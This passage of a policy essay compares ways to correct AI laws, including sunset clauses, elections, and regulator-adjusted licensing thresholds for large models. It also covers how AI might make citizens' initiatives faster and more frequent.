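| Sunset clause | On a fixed date | A whole law | Refusal to renew |
| Election every two years | Up to two years, plus time to legislate | Any policy, including the goals | A new majority undoing the last one's work |

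Suppose a law requires a licence for models above a certain size and lets a regulator double or halve that threshold every three months, within limits set by the law. If the evidence kept supporting increases, the regulator could raise the threshold 16-fold in a year, enough to keep up with METR's time horizon, which grows about sevenfold a year. A mistaken decision would leave the threshold off by a factor of two for three months. A new majority, by contrast, could move the threshold from one limit to the other in a single vote, or abolish it, and the change might last until that majority lost power.

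Staged permission and delegated thresholds with firm limits therefore look much safer than shorter terms for correcting details. Shorter terms also give legislators less reason to learn a difficult subject. Sunset clauses are the riskiest of the four alternatives, since a small group can end a useful law by doing nothing. No one has compared these methods directly, so this ranking is based on how they work and on a few cases.

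AI may make popular votes more frequent, whether or not governments want this. Altman (2026) argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* that AI can draft citizens' initiatives, organise signature collection and tailor messages to each voter, so campaigns that once took years could take days. The argument relies on an imagined European referendum, but the costs it describes are plainly falling. Countries that allow such votes could require a minimum period between the signatures and the ballot to leave time for debate.

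None of the smaller methods can replace an election when a policy's goal is wrong. Utah's officials can tighten the conditions of a trial but have no authority to decide whether machines should practise medicine. A regulator could adjust its thresholds perfectly for years under a law whose purpose most voters had come to reject.
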